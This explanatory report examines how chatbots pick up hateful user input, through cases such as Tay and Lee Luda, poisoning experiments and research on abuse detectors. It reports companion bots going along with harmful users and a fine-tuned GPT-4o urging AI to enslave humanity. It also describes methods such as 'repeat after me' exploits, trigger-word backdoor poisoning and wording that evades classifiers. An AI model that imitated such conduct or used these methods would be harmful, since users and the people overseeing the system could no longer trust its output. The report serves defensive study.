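# Chatbots that recognise hateful input, decline it and do not learn it

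## How users' words get into a chatbot's behaviour

Many chatbots adapt to their users. They pick up a user's tone, keep notes on a user's preferences, or receive further training on past conversations. This makes them more useful, but it also lets users change what they say. If users write hateful things, a chatbot can end up repeating them, as Microsoft's Tay did within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. This report uses "absorption" to mean that a user's content changes what a chatbot says, either in the same conversation or later to other people.

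### Weights and context

Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

The model's weights and its context determine those probabilities. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same while people chat with the bot. The context is all the text the model receives for a given reply: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any web pages or saved notes that the surrounding software adds. In symbols, the model computes P(next token | context; weights).

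A user's words can change a reply only by entering the context or by changing the weights. Words in the context lose their effect once they drop out of it. A change to the weights affects every user's conversations until the developer trains the model again or replaces it. The weights change only when a developer decides to run a separate round of training, although people often assume that typing to a chatbot is enough to change them.

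### Six routes

Suppose that one user is fond of the greeting "ahoy".

The most direct way for users to put words into a chatbot's output is to tell it to repeat them. If a user types "repeat after me: ahoy, shipmates", a bot that follows instructions prints the phrase. The instruction affects only that message, though the phrase becomes part of the context for the next reply. Nobody else sees it in a private chat, but on a public social network it appears under the bot's name, and screenshots can circulate long afterwards.

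A chatbot can mirror a user's style without being told to. A user might write ten messages in pirate talk and get an eleventh reply that opens with "ahoy", because a model trained to continue text tends to continue it in the same style. The mirroring lasts as long as the messages stay in the context, and it normally doesn't affect other users. Hostile language can spread the same way. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of companion chatbots (programs that people treat as friends or partners), ran OpenAI's moderation tool over users' dialogues and marked the first turn at which each side's harm score passed 0.5. Users overwhelmingly passed that score first, and the bots followed. The bots played along in 45–70% of cases and rarely refused or changed the subject.

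*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) had chatbots talk with people who had posted toxic comments online. The study analysed 150 of the 553 conversations closely. Some users demeaned the bots or tried to manipulate them, but the bots never responded with anger or frustration. A good part of the difference from companion apps is probably that these bots were meant to persuade people, whereas a companion app is meant to please its user.

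Stored memory carries the effect into later conversations. If the software saves the note "likes nautical greetings" and adds it to the context a month later, the chatbot greets the user with "ahoy" even though nobody has mentioned ships in that chat. The note continues to affect replies until someone deletes it. It affects other people only if they share the account or the chatbot keeps one memory for a whole group.

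A bot that looks up public posts before answering puts strangers' words into the context. If hundreds of people post, as a joke, that the mayor of a harbour town opens council meetings with "ahoy", the bot can repeat this as fact to someone who asks about the mayor and has never seen the joke. The model's weights have not changed, but the posts can affect answers to any user for as long as they stay online and the search keeps finding them. xAI's Grok drew on users' extremist posts on X when it produced antisemitic replies in July 2025.

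Training on chat logs does change the weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for chatbots. The developer splits each conversation into pairs, each made up of a context (the previous k turns, x₁ to xₖ) and a response (the next turn, xₖ₊₁). Training then adjusts the weights to make that response more probable after that context. If enough logged conversations contain the greeting "ahoy", the bot will use it with new users until someone retrains it. Some developers repeat the fine-tuning at intervals on recent chats, which is called dialog-based learning.

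What a chatbot learns from users in training depends largely on whose turns the developer treats as responses to imitate. If every turn counts, the chatbot learns to imitate users' own sentences. If only the bot's turns count, it still learns users' words wherever the bot mirrored them in the original chat, and training makes permanent a mirroring habit that would otherwise have ended with that chat.

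Cheruvu and colleagues point out that a developer who collects conversations from a forum such as Reddit will pick up toxic ones by accident, even if no attacker is involved. They also list several forms of data poisoning, in which attackers plant harmful examples in training data. In one form, attackers pose as ordinary users of a bot that learns from its chats.

Training on feedback differs from the other routes because the user need not supply any words. If users press thumbs-up whenever a reply opens with "ahoy", and the developer trains the model towards replies that people liked, soon everybody gets the greeting until further training undoes it. Corrections and follow-up messages can also serve as feedback. A vote contains no words, so a filter that searches the logs for hateful language will find nothing in it.

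### Recognising, declining and not learning

"Handling hate" covers three separate tasks. The bot, or the software around it, has to recognise that a message is hateful. The bot has to decline it by replying without joining in. The developer has to keep the message out of whatever the bot learns from later. Success at one task does not bring success at the others, though people often treat them as one.

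The companion bots show the first gap. They went along with their users even though the researchers could identify the harmful turns with an off-the-shelf moderation tool. A bot can also decline hateful input without recognising it. A delivery company's bot that answers only questions about parcels will decline a hateful message in the same way as it declines a request for a poem.

When a bot recognises a hateful message and politely declines it, the annoyed user may press thumbs-down. If the developer trains on those votes without checking who cast them or why, the next version will decline less often. A bot whose developer never trains on user data cannot permanently learn hate from its users, but it may still mirror them freely within a conversation.

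### Hate, abuse and talk about hate

Hateful content is language that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion, sex or nationality. Abusive input is broader and covers any user message that insults, harasses or spreads hate, whether aimed at the bot or at other people. "You useless machine" is abusive but not hateful. A polite request to agree that people from a certain country are all thieves is hateful even if it contains no swear words. Some messages both insult the bot and demean a group. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that earlier research often found gendered verbal abuse of bots that present as feminine.

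A chatbot should decline hate against other people, but not every message that contains offensive words. Someone who swears at a bot after its third wrong answer usually has a fair complaint and needs a better answer. Other users quote or discuss hate because they want help, such as a historian who pastes in a propaganda leaflet to ask how it persuaded readers, or a teenager who repeats an insult from school and asks what to do. Turning these users away is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one.

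Standard tools are not much use for making these distinctions. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* points out that content classifiers measure whether language is toxic, not whether the user has directed it at the assistant. The bot's replies also need to be read in context. Cheruvu and colleagues rightly judge a reply by the last few turns before it, since "I completely agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather and hateful after a slur.

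At least one company now treats abuse of a chatbot as a problem in itself, separate from whether the bot will pass hatred on to someone else. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, according to the Taiwanese reporter 葉 in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (2026). Ordinary frustration, criticism and adversarial testing remain acceptable (Slashdot, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, 2026). The company concedes that there is no evidence Claude can suffer, and justifies the rule by uncertainty about whether AI systems are conscious.

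### Precision and recall

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. An abuse detector is a classifier that gives each message a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags messages that score above a chosen threshold. Two measures of its performance are precision, the share of flagged messages that are abusive, and recall, the share of abusive messages that it flags.

If 50 of 1,000 messages are abusive, and a detector flags 40 of those and 20 harmless ones, its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Raising the detector's threshold would usually mean fewer false alarms and more misses.

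Which kind of error matters more depends on the task. If the bot declines every flagged message, the 20 false alarms matter more, because it turns away 20 people for no reason. If the developer instead deletes flagged messages from the training data, the 10 misses matter more, because they make up just over 1% of the 940 messages that remain. Cheruvu and colleagues, citing earlier attack experiments, give 1% as an example of a toxic share large enough to make a chatbot toxic. Ten stray insults are probably less potent than examples an attacker has planted on purpose, but 80% recall still leaves little margin of safety.

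Deleting conversations more aggressively also removes harmless ones that would have taught the bot to talk well. Developers may be able to avoid this trade-off with a training method that limits how much toxic language the bot learns, even when the classifier misses much of it. When Cheruvu and colleagues used a classifier whose recall on one kind of toxic language had dropped by as much as 85%, their training method still held the chatbot's toxicity down.

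Precision also falls when abuse is rare. If only 5 messages in 1,000 are abusive, the same detector, which catches 80% of abuse and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless messages, catches 4 abusive messages and flags about 21 harmless ones. Its precision drops from 67% to 16%, so anyone who quotes a detector's precision should also say how common abuse was in the test.

### How often people insult chatbots

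In November 2026 news outlets reported a finding by Searchable, an analytics company, that a third of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. Searchable analysed messages and did not question people, although NEWStalk 870's *Are You Mean To Your AI Chatbot?* (2026) calls the study a survey. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), the sample was 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, voluntarily shared by users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Searchable counted swear words and slurs and found 19.1 derogatory terms per 10,000 words.

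The headline number refers to chatbot users, not to Americans in general. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) implies that a third of users would be about a sixth of adults. People who volunteer their messages may also differ from people who don't. The number includes anyone who has sworn at least once in a year, which someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily do.

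Surveys differ widely on how many people insult chatbots. The German industry association Bitkom asked 1,005 people whether they had ever insulted their AI bot, and 6% said they had (9% of men and 3% of women), according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. In a survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, most people said they had sworn at one at least once, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. A June 2024 poll of 2,000 Americans covered attitudes instead. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports that 27% agreed it is fine to be rude to AI or shout at it, since it has no feelings. The samples, countries and questions all differ. People may also play down their own rudeness or forget it, while Searchable's count does not depend on memory.

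葉 reports that 52% of the hostile messages came after the bot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal on safety grounds or a lecture. Much of this abuse is irritation at the bot's failures, and the angry message often contains a correct report of the mistake. A developer who removes every abusive message before training also loses those reports.

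Searchable's figures don't show how much of the language was hateful, because they count swear words and slurs together. Such a count doesn't distinguish swearing about a broken spreadsheet from attacking a religion, and it misses hate expressed in polite language. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real conversations from five platforms, scored them with automatic toxicity classifiers and found low averages, from 0.0088 for Perplexity to 0.0407 for Claude. These scores don't isolate hate either, but they suggest that most messages a detector checks will be harmless, which gives it many chances to raise false alarms.

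## How unfiltered learning produced harmful chatbots

Most of what people type to chatbots is harmless, but ordinary users did not outweigh hostile ones in the case of Microsoft's Tay. Tay has become the standard example of unfiltered learning, which means updating a bot from user data without checking what the data contain or who supplied them. However, how much Tay learned is less clear than most retellings suggest.

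### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes it as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to Fortune (2016), Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person.

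As precautions, Microsoft had filtered the public data it used to build Tay, tried the bot out on varied groups of users and stress-tested it. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that Tay also had prepared replies for some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014.

Users soon found that if they typed "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever they typed next under its own name, CNNMoney reported. Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Many of these users came from the notorious message boards 4chan and 8chan, according to *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Within a day Tay had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, some of them aimed at particular people. Microsoft deleted some of the worst and took the bot offline. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets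 in sixteen hours, or about a hundred a minute, according to *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020).

On Friday Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and took full responsibility for Microsoft's failure to foresee this kind of attack. Tay would return, he wrote, only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. But Rivas and colleagues report that Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March while testing it, and that the bot repeatedly tweeted the same sentence, telling people that they were too fast and should rest.

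### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Lee never explained what the vulnerability was, as Vanian noticed at the time. The launch, the tweets, the shutdown and the apology are on record. Reporters described the "repeat after me" trick within days, but how the hateful language got into the rest of Tay's tweets is a matter of inference. Microsoft described the attack as coordinated, and reports about the message boards support this, but the company did not say in its apology how many accounts took part or who organised them.

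It's possible that Tay did little more than follow instructions, in which case nothing one user typed affected what it said to the next.

Tay may also have stored users' phrases and reused them with other people. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who did not work on Tay, describes roughly this process in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*. He thinks "learning" is the wrong word for statistically recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. Whatever it is called, the process would still be absorption, because it would let one user's hatred reach strangers. Hammond's remedy was to give the bot enough knowledge to notice when somebody was manipulating it.

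Rivas and colleagues go further, writing that every new conversation went into a database that the model then trained itself on, and that Tay added phrases from "repeat after me" to its vocabulary. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes Tay as parroting remarks at first and later generating its own.

The public evidence can't establish which of the three possibilities explains Tay's hateful tweets. Rivas and colleagues say that Tay went from liking humans to hating everybody "in minutes", but their own table shows more than twelve hours between the two tweets they quote. Even a steady decline overnight would prove little, because a bot that only repeated what users told it to say would also have got worse as more people learned they could make it do so. A log showing one user's hateful phrase turning up, unprompted, in a reply to somebody else would be better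 evidence, but Microsoft has not released such logs. Tay likely reused some of its users' language, since the company had advertised that it would improve through conversation. The possibility that the model was retrained within sixteen hours is the least well supported.

If Tay mostly repeated what users wrote, Microsoft could have fixed the problem by disabling that feature or checking each tweet before posting it. If Tay learned from users, Microsoft also needed to check the messages it learned from. CNNMoney suggested that the company had filtered Tay's original data but not what the bot picked up later, which would be a serious gap either way.

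### Why XiaoIce fared better

Microsoft had reason to think a bot like Tay could work. A similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which it had released in China in 2014, had caused no scandal like Tay's, and some 40 million people were using it by 2016, according to Microsoft. (Vanian gives a smaller number, 15 million people chatting with it out of 40 million followers on the social network Weibo.)

The most popular explanation is censorship. Vanian argues that XiaoIce learned language from a heavily policed internet, where local watchdogs would probably stop trolls who tried to corrupt it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a similar argument by Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica. Bright adds that users hold back because they could lose their accounts, and that nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because censors would delete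 the messages.

Censorship explains the absence of political embarrassments better than the absence of hate, because censors remove what offends the authorities, and much contempt for women or foreigners might not offend them. Still, if this explanation is even partly right, XiaoIce did not show that unfiltered learning was safe, because censors were already filtering what it learned from, and Microsoft lost that protection when it moved the idea to Twitter.

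XiaoIce and Tay also had different audiences. People turned to XiaoIce when they had a broken heart or had lost a job, according to a New York Times report that the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics quotes. Users who want comfort have little reason to sabotage the bot. Tay offered amusement in front of a crowd, and some people in that crowd most enjoyed breaking it. But XiaoIce's audience of millions in China must have included some troublemakers too, so a friendlier public is unlikely to be the full explanation.

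There is little information about XiaoIce's design. CNNMoney says that it works similarly to Tay, but not whether it would repeat phrases on command or reuse one user's words with another. If it did neither, that alone could explain much of the difference in the two bots' behaviour. They also differed in country, language, audience and perhaps code, and only Tay is known to have faced an organised attack. Comparing two cases can't separate all these causes.

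### Who was to blame

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have expected something like this. They define learning software as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers can usually trace an error in ordinary software to its code, because the software stops changing when they release it. Learning software keeps changing, so its developers can't be confident about what it will do next. The three argue that developers should therefore assume it will misbehave in ways they haven't thought of, and keep it from the public until they have tested it thoroughly in a controlled setting. In their view, not knowing what a program will do doesn't excuse releasing it. They had been publishing such warnings since 2008.

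Miller and colleagues are not impressed that Microsoft shut Tay down quickly. They think staff should have watched Tay closely enough on its first day to stop offensive tweets before the public saw them, which would also have left the attackers unsure whether their efforts were working. Because Tay posted a hundred tweets a minute, this would have required a very large team or a much slower bot, and slowing the bot might have been a good idea. Miller and colleagues also point out that Tay could not judge the credibility of the people who talked to it, and they doubt that a university review board would have approved the experiment.

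Their general argument is rather broad. If unpredictability alone makes a release reckless, then releasing XiaoIce was reckless too, despite its two years of apparently good behaviour. A narrower argument is more convincing: Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse without any theory of learning software. Rivas and colleagues recall that Twitter's chief executive had admitted in 2015 that the company was bad at dealing with abuse and trolls. Microsoft itself had prepared for many kinds of abuse, yet it released a bot that would tweet whatever a stranger told it to repeat.

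The attackers were to blame for the hatred, as the usual reply holds, but Microsoft was also to blame for leaving Tay open to it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics complains that many news stories treated Tay as a mirror of online conversation and ignored the group that had deliberately polluted it. That complaint is fair, and it means that Tay's tweets are poor evidence of what Twitter users in general were like. Microsoft still accepted responsibility in its apology. Miller and colleagues count the people who train a bot, who in this case included the attackers, among those responsible for the harm it does. Microsoft, rather than the attackers, could have been expected to prevent a repeat.

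### Lee Luda

Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, gave hateful answers to plain questions. The start-up Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. It had attracted more than 750,000 users by the time Scatter Lab suspended it on 11 January 2021, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). When asked for its opinion of lesbians, Luda had said that it hated them. It had also demeaned disabled people and objected to reserved seats for pregnant women on public transport, The Korea Times (2021) reported.

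Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* summarises the findings of an investigation by South Korea's data protection regulator. Scatter Lab ran two other apps that collected people's private messages, Text At and Science of Love, the second of which analysed them to give dating advice. The company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of these apps. It then filled a separate database with 100 million messages by women in their twenties. When somebody wrote to Luda, the model selected one of those messages as the reply.

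Luda's answers were therefore sentences that real people had written in private. The bot could send a stranger something a woman had once typed to her boyfriend, without the original context, as if it were the bot's own opinion. The hateful replies most likely came from this database of private messages, which existed before Luda had any users.

Some reports blame Luda's users. The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) says that users were training the bot to produce hate speech, and that groups in some online communities were training it to respond to sexual commands. The sexual campaign seems well attested, and The Korea Times also describes users who boasted online of how they had trained Luda. The claim is weaker for the hateful remarks. If the regulator's description is complete, users could steer Luda towards the worst messages in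 its database but could not add new ones. A coordinated attack wasn't necessary to make Luda say hateful things, since it made the remarks about lesbians when a user simply asked about them.

Luda is a better documented case of unfiltered learning than Tay, although it learned from the messages of people who were customers of other apps. Most of them did not know they were contributing to a chatbot. The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight privacy violations, not for the hate speech.

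Scatter Lab had tried to filter what Luda said. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that some 2,000 people tested the bot for about six months before the launch, and that the company banned the biased and violent keywords that turned up in their conversations. Then 820,000 people used it and found many more ways to draw out discriminatory remarks. When the scandal broke, Scatter Lab first responded by adding more keywords to the list, as Asia Economy's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reported (Iruda is another spelling of the bot's name).

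A longer keyword list would have helped only partly, because it could not account for context. The word "disgusting" is harmless in a conversation about spoiled milk but hateful as an answer to a question about lesbians, and a keyword list can only block both uses or allow both.

### What Scatter Lab changed

Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab decided, within days of the suspension, to discard both Luda's database and its model. It had erased both by August 2021. The company asked users of Science of Love for fresh consent and removed identifying details from their messages. It also stopped using people's sentences as replies. The new Luda would instead learn sentence structure from the data and fill it with different content.

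To keep out hate, Scatter Lab wrote guidelines based on government advice and AI ethics research, and had three people check whether the data were discriminatory. Kim told 채 that the company used three because such judgements are subjective. Scatter Lab officially released Luda 2.0 in October 2022 with a model called Luda Gen1, which generates each reply during the conversation, according to Asia Economy's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

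Generating new sentences protects privacy more than it prevents hate, because a model can express an old prejudice in new words. Cleaning the data probably does more to prevent hate, but it's hard to tell how well it worked. Asia Economy reports that in a three-week test each user talked to the new Luda about 40% more per week than to the previous model, but that measures the bot's popularity and doesn't show whether it became less hateful.

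Scatter Lab has since moved on to Zeta, an app on which mostly teenage users role-play with invented characters. Moon (2025) reports in *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* that the app often shows users two possible replies and that the company trains the model on which one they pick. Scatter Lab thus no longer copies private messages into a bot's replies, but users who keep picking the crueller reply can make the model crueller. The company says that it uses AI to detect abuse. Its lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon that no filter could be flawless with 2.3 billion conversations a month.

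### Poisoning a chatbot in the laboratory

Tay and Luda do not show how much bad data it takes to spoil a chatbot, because nobody could rerun them with more or less of it. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of bad data in laboratory experiments, reported in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* at ACSAC, a computer security conference. They regard Tay as a case of dialog-based learning (repeated fine-tuning on recent chats), though they concede that there is little technical information about the incident.

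The researchers attacked two chatbots. They made the first, DD-BART, by fine-tuning a language model with 140 million parameters on about 13,000 everyday dialogues. The second was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, which Facebook had trained on carefully chosen conversations to make it empathetic, knowledgeable and engaging.

Using human volunteers would have been expensive and ethically awkward, so other chatbots played the users. Each victim bot took part in 24,000 conversations of ten turns. In a chosen share of them, an automated troll joined in and made toxic remarks at each of its turns. The researchers then fine-tuned the victim on a random half of the material, about 60,000 pairs of context and response. Only the users' turns, including the troll's, served as responses to imitate. This is normal in dialog-based learning because a bot that imitates itself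 reinforces its own mistakes.

Finally, they gave the retrained bot 1,000 clean contexts and 1,000 toxic ones, and used a classifier to count its toxic replies. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results. "Toxic" here means any language harmful to a user, so it covers insults and threats as well as hateful content. The table gives the percentage of replies that were toxic when the troll was a chatbot trained for the purpose.

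| Conversations poisoned | DD-BART, clean context | DD-BART, toxic context | BlenderBot, clean context | BlenderBot, toxic context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 9.58 | 0.20 | 4.64 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 37.80 | 2.66 | 24.38 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 60.52 | 7.60 | 40.06 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, or at most about 600 of the 60,000 training pairs, DD-BART still rarely gave toxic replies to clean contexts (roughly one in 800). But it gave toxic replies to almost one in ten toxic contexts, fifteen times the unpoisoned bot's rate.

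The harm depends on who is talking to the bot. If one context in twenty were toxic, the figures for DD-BART at 1% imply that about 0.6% of its replies would be toxic, and about four in five of those would be in conversations that were already toxic. A service that sends a million replies a day would still send about 6,000 toxic ones. "Spoiled" would be an odd description of such a bot, but it fits DD-BART at 30%, when more than a fifth of its replies to clean contexts were toxic.

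The toxic test contexts came from Reddit threads that had already drawn a toxic response, so they were unusually provocative and may have raised the measured toxicity rates. But Weeks and colleagues had tuned their classifier to avoid false alarms, and it missed about a third of the toxic comments in its test data, so the true rates may well be higher. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones, and both bots are very small by current standards. BlenderBot's better results suggest that careful earlier training gives some protection, but the two bots also differ in size.

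An attacker can also make the toxicity harder to notice with a backdoor attack, in which poisoned examples teach the bot to be toxic only when a certain word appears. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of clean messages that contained the word and to just over 1% of those that didn't. A developer who tested such a bot on ordinary messages could easily miss the problem. BlenderBot resisted varied poisoned examples, but repetitive ones raised its rate of toxic replies to 71%. Duplicates are easier for a developer to find, however.

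Filtering worked well against a troll who did not try to evade it. With 30% of conversations poisoned, filtering both the training data and the bot's replies cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies to toxic contexts from 61% to 5% and eliminated its toxic replies to clean contexts. When the troll used synonyms to get past the filter, the rate for toxic contexts rose to 18%. Google's Perspective API, a widely used commercial filter, caught only 17% of the toxic material at its recommended threshold, and the researchers had to lower the threshold considerably to make it useful.

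All these filters depend on the developer having some idea of what the toxic material will look like. A filter trained only on insults caught 70% of the toxic material aimed at DD-BART, compared with 97% for one trained on several kinds of toxic language. Optimus, a later defence by some of the same researchers, is meant to work even when the filter misses a lot.

### When bad data in one area changes everything else

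Weeks and colleagues counted toxic replies but did not examine whether the poisoned bots behaved worse in other ways. Research on "emergent misalignment" studies such wider effects, in which training on bad examples of one narrow kind makes a model behave badly in areas the examples did not cover.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and does not mention the security holes. The examples contained no opinions or hateful language. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. When asked whom it would invite to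 dinner, the model sometimes named leading Nazis. Misaligned answers were much rarer on a broader set of questions fixed in advance.

A control experiment helps to explain this. The researchers kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples stayed well behaved, so the code itself was evidently not the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to be an assistant that secretly harms people, and that it carried this character over into everything else. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found support for this inside the model. Affected models showed a stronger pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona", and adjusting that pattern made the bad behaviour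 stronger or weaker.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad medical advice instead of code, and in small models with as few as half a billion parameters. The BlenderBot that Weeks and colleagues attacked was close to that size, so their bots may have changed in ways that a count of toxic replies would not show.

This work is good evidence that narrow data can make an agent misbehave broadly, but much weaker evidence that a small amount is enough. Six thousand examples are very few compared with everything GPT-4o had been trained on before, but they made up the entire fine-tuning set, and every one of them was bad. With 500 examples the effect was weaker. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, broad misalignment appeared only once the bad ones reached a certain share of the data, which ranged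 from a quarter to three quarters depending on the subject. A developer who fine-tunes on ordinary chat logs would rarely reach such a share without an organised attack or a very hostile set of users. The damage was also fairly easy to undo, since fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

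## Recognising abusive messages

The simplest abuse detector is a list of banned keywords, like the one Scatter Lab kept extending for Luda. Other detectors learn from labelled examples, and the newest compare each message with a written policy. All make mistakes, and because abuse is rare, even a good detector can be wrong about most of the messages it flags.

### Word lists

A word list flags any message that contains one of its entries. It takes little compute, and a developer can always see why it flagged a message. But it also flags swearing out of frustration or for emphasis, and it misses abuse written in ordinary words.

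*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) tested how well a word list of about 1,800 entries detected abuse in messages that people had sent to three real chatbots. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. Averaged over the abusive and the harmless messages, the list scored 55 out of 100, compared with 32 for random guessing and 89 for the best trained classifier. Many of the messages had been selected using the same list, so its exact score is weak evidence about word lists in general, but the gap between the list and the classifier is probably too large for the selection to explain.

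### Trained classifiers

To train a classifier, developers collect thousands of messages, ask people to label each one as abusive or harmless, and adjust the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Many classifiers build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a message into a list of numbers, h, that represents the message as a whole (768 numbers in the smaller version). A final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

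p(abusive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The software flags the message if p is above the threshold.

BERT takes account of word order. A simpler classifier that averages the meanings of individual words can't distinguish "you are smart, not stupid" from "you are stupid, not smart". *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a BERT classifier reached an F1 score of 83 for offensive comments, compared with 71 for a word-averaging one.

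For years, many websites and researchers used Google's Perspective API, a ready-made classifier. It will go out of service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers users no help in moving to a replacement.

### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose that a chatbot receives one million messages and 2% of them are abusive. A detector catches 90% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It therefore flags 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000 abusive messages and 0.03 × 980,000 = 29,400 non-abusive ones, so only 38% of its flags are correct. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because this detector scores 97%, while one that never flagged anything would score 98%.

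The middle row of this table shows the detector just described, and the other rows show what it might do at a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Abuse caught | Harmless messages flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Abuse missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 10% | 19,400 | 98,000 | 600 | 17% |
| Middle | 90% | 3% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 2,000 | 38% |
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 14,000 | 4,900 | 6,000 | 74% |

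Lowering the threshold from the middle setting catches 1,400 more abusive messages but raises 68,600 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra catch. That would be far too many if the bot scolded everyone it flagged. It could be acceptable for choosing training data, because less than 0.1% of the remaining messages would be abusive, compared with 0.6% at the high setting. A developer can therefore use one detector with two thresholds, a low one for filtering training data and a higher one for deciding when to scold.

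Two per cent is a realistic estimate of the share of public posts that are abusive. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe, a category that also included pornography and self-harm. Bluesky's own moderation system flagged none of the safe posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones.

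### Messages written to fool the detector

A detector trained on ordinary insults is easy to evade. Dinan and colleagues therefore had people try to evade their detector, then trained it on the attempts that succeeded.

They started with the BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Each worker could earn up to five points and had two attempts at each point. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the classifier on them and asked workers to fool both the new version and the original. After three rounds they had 3,000 successful messages, and they added nine times as many harmless ones from everyday conversations. For comparison,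 they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to fool.

Workers found the task harder each round, and their average score fell from 4.56 points in the first to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the third round, 83% of the messages they tried still got past the original detector, but only 18% also got past the retrained one.

On held-out messages from the first round, the detector trained on ordinary offensive messages missed 42%, while the one trained on all three rounds of attacks missed 14%. On third-round messages, they missed 92% and 50% respectively. However, when the researchers tested the attack-trained detector on Wikipedia comments again, 29% of its flags were wrong, compared with 15% for the original.

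The workers' messages also show that the original detector had relied partly on profanity. In samples of 100, 13% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, but none of the first-round attacks did. The attacks used negation and figurative language about twice as often, and more of them required knowledge of the world, such as which animals people object to eating.

In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average score rose again, to 2.89, and 77% of the attempts got past both detectors. When a person mentioned working at a gas station, one worker replied with a sentence, inoffensive by itself, about following a dream of not working in one.

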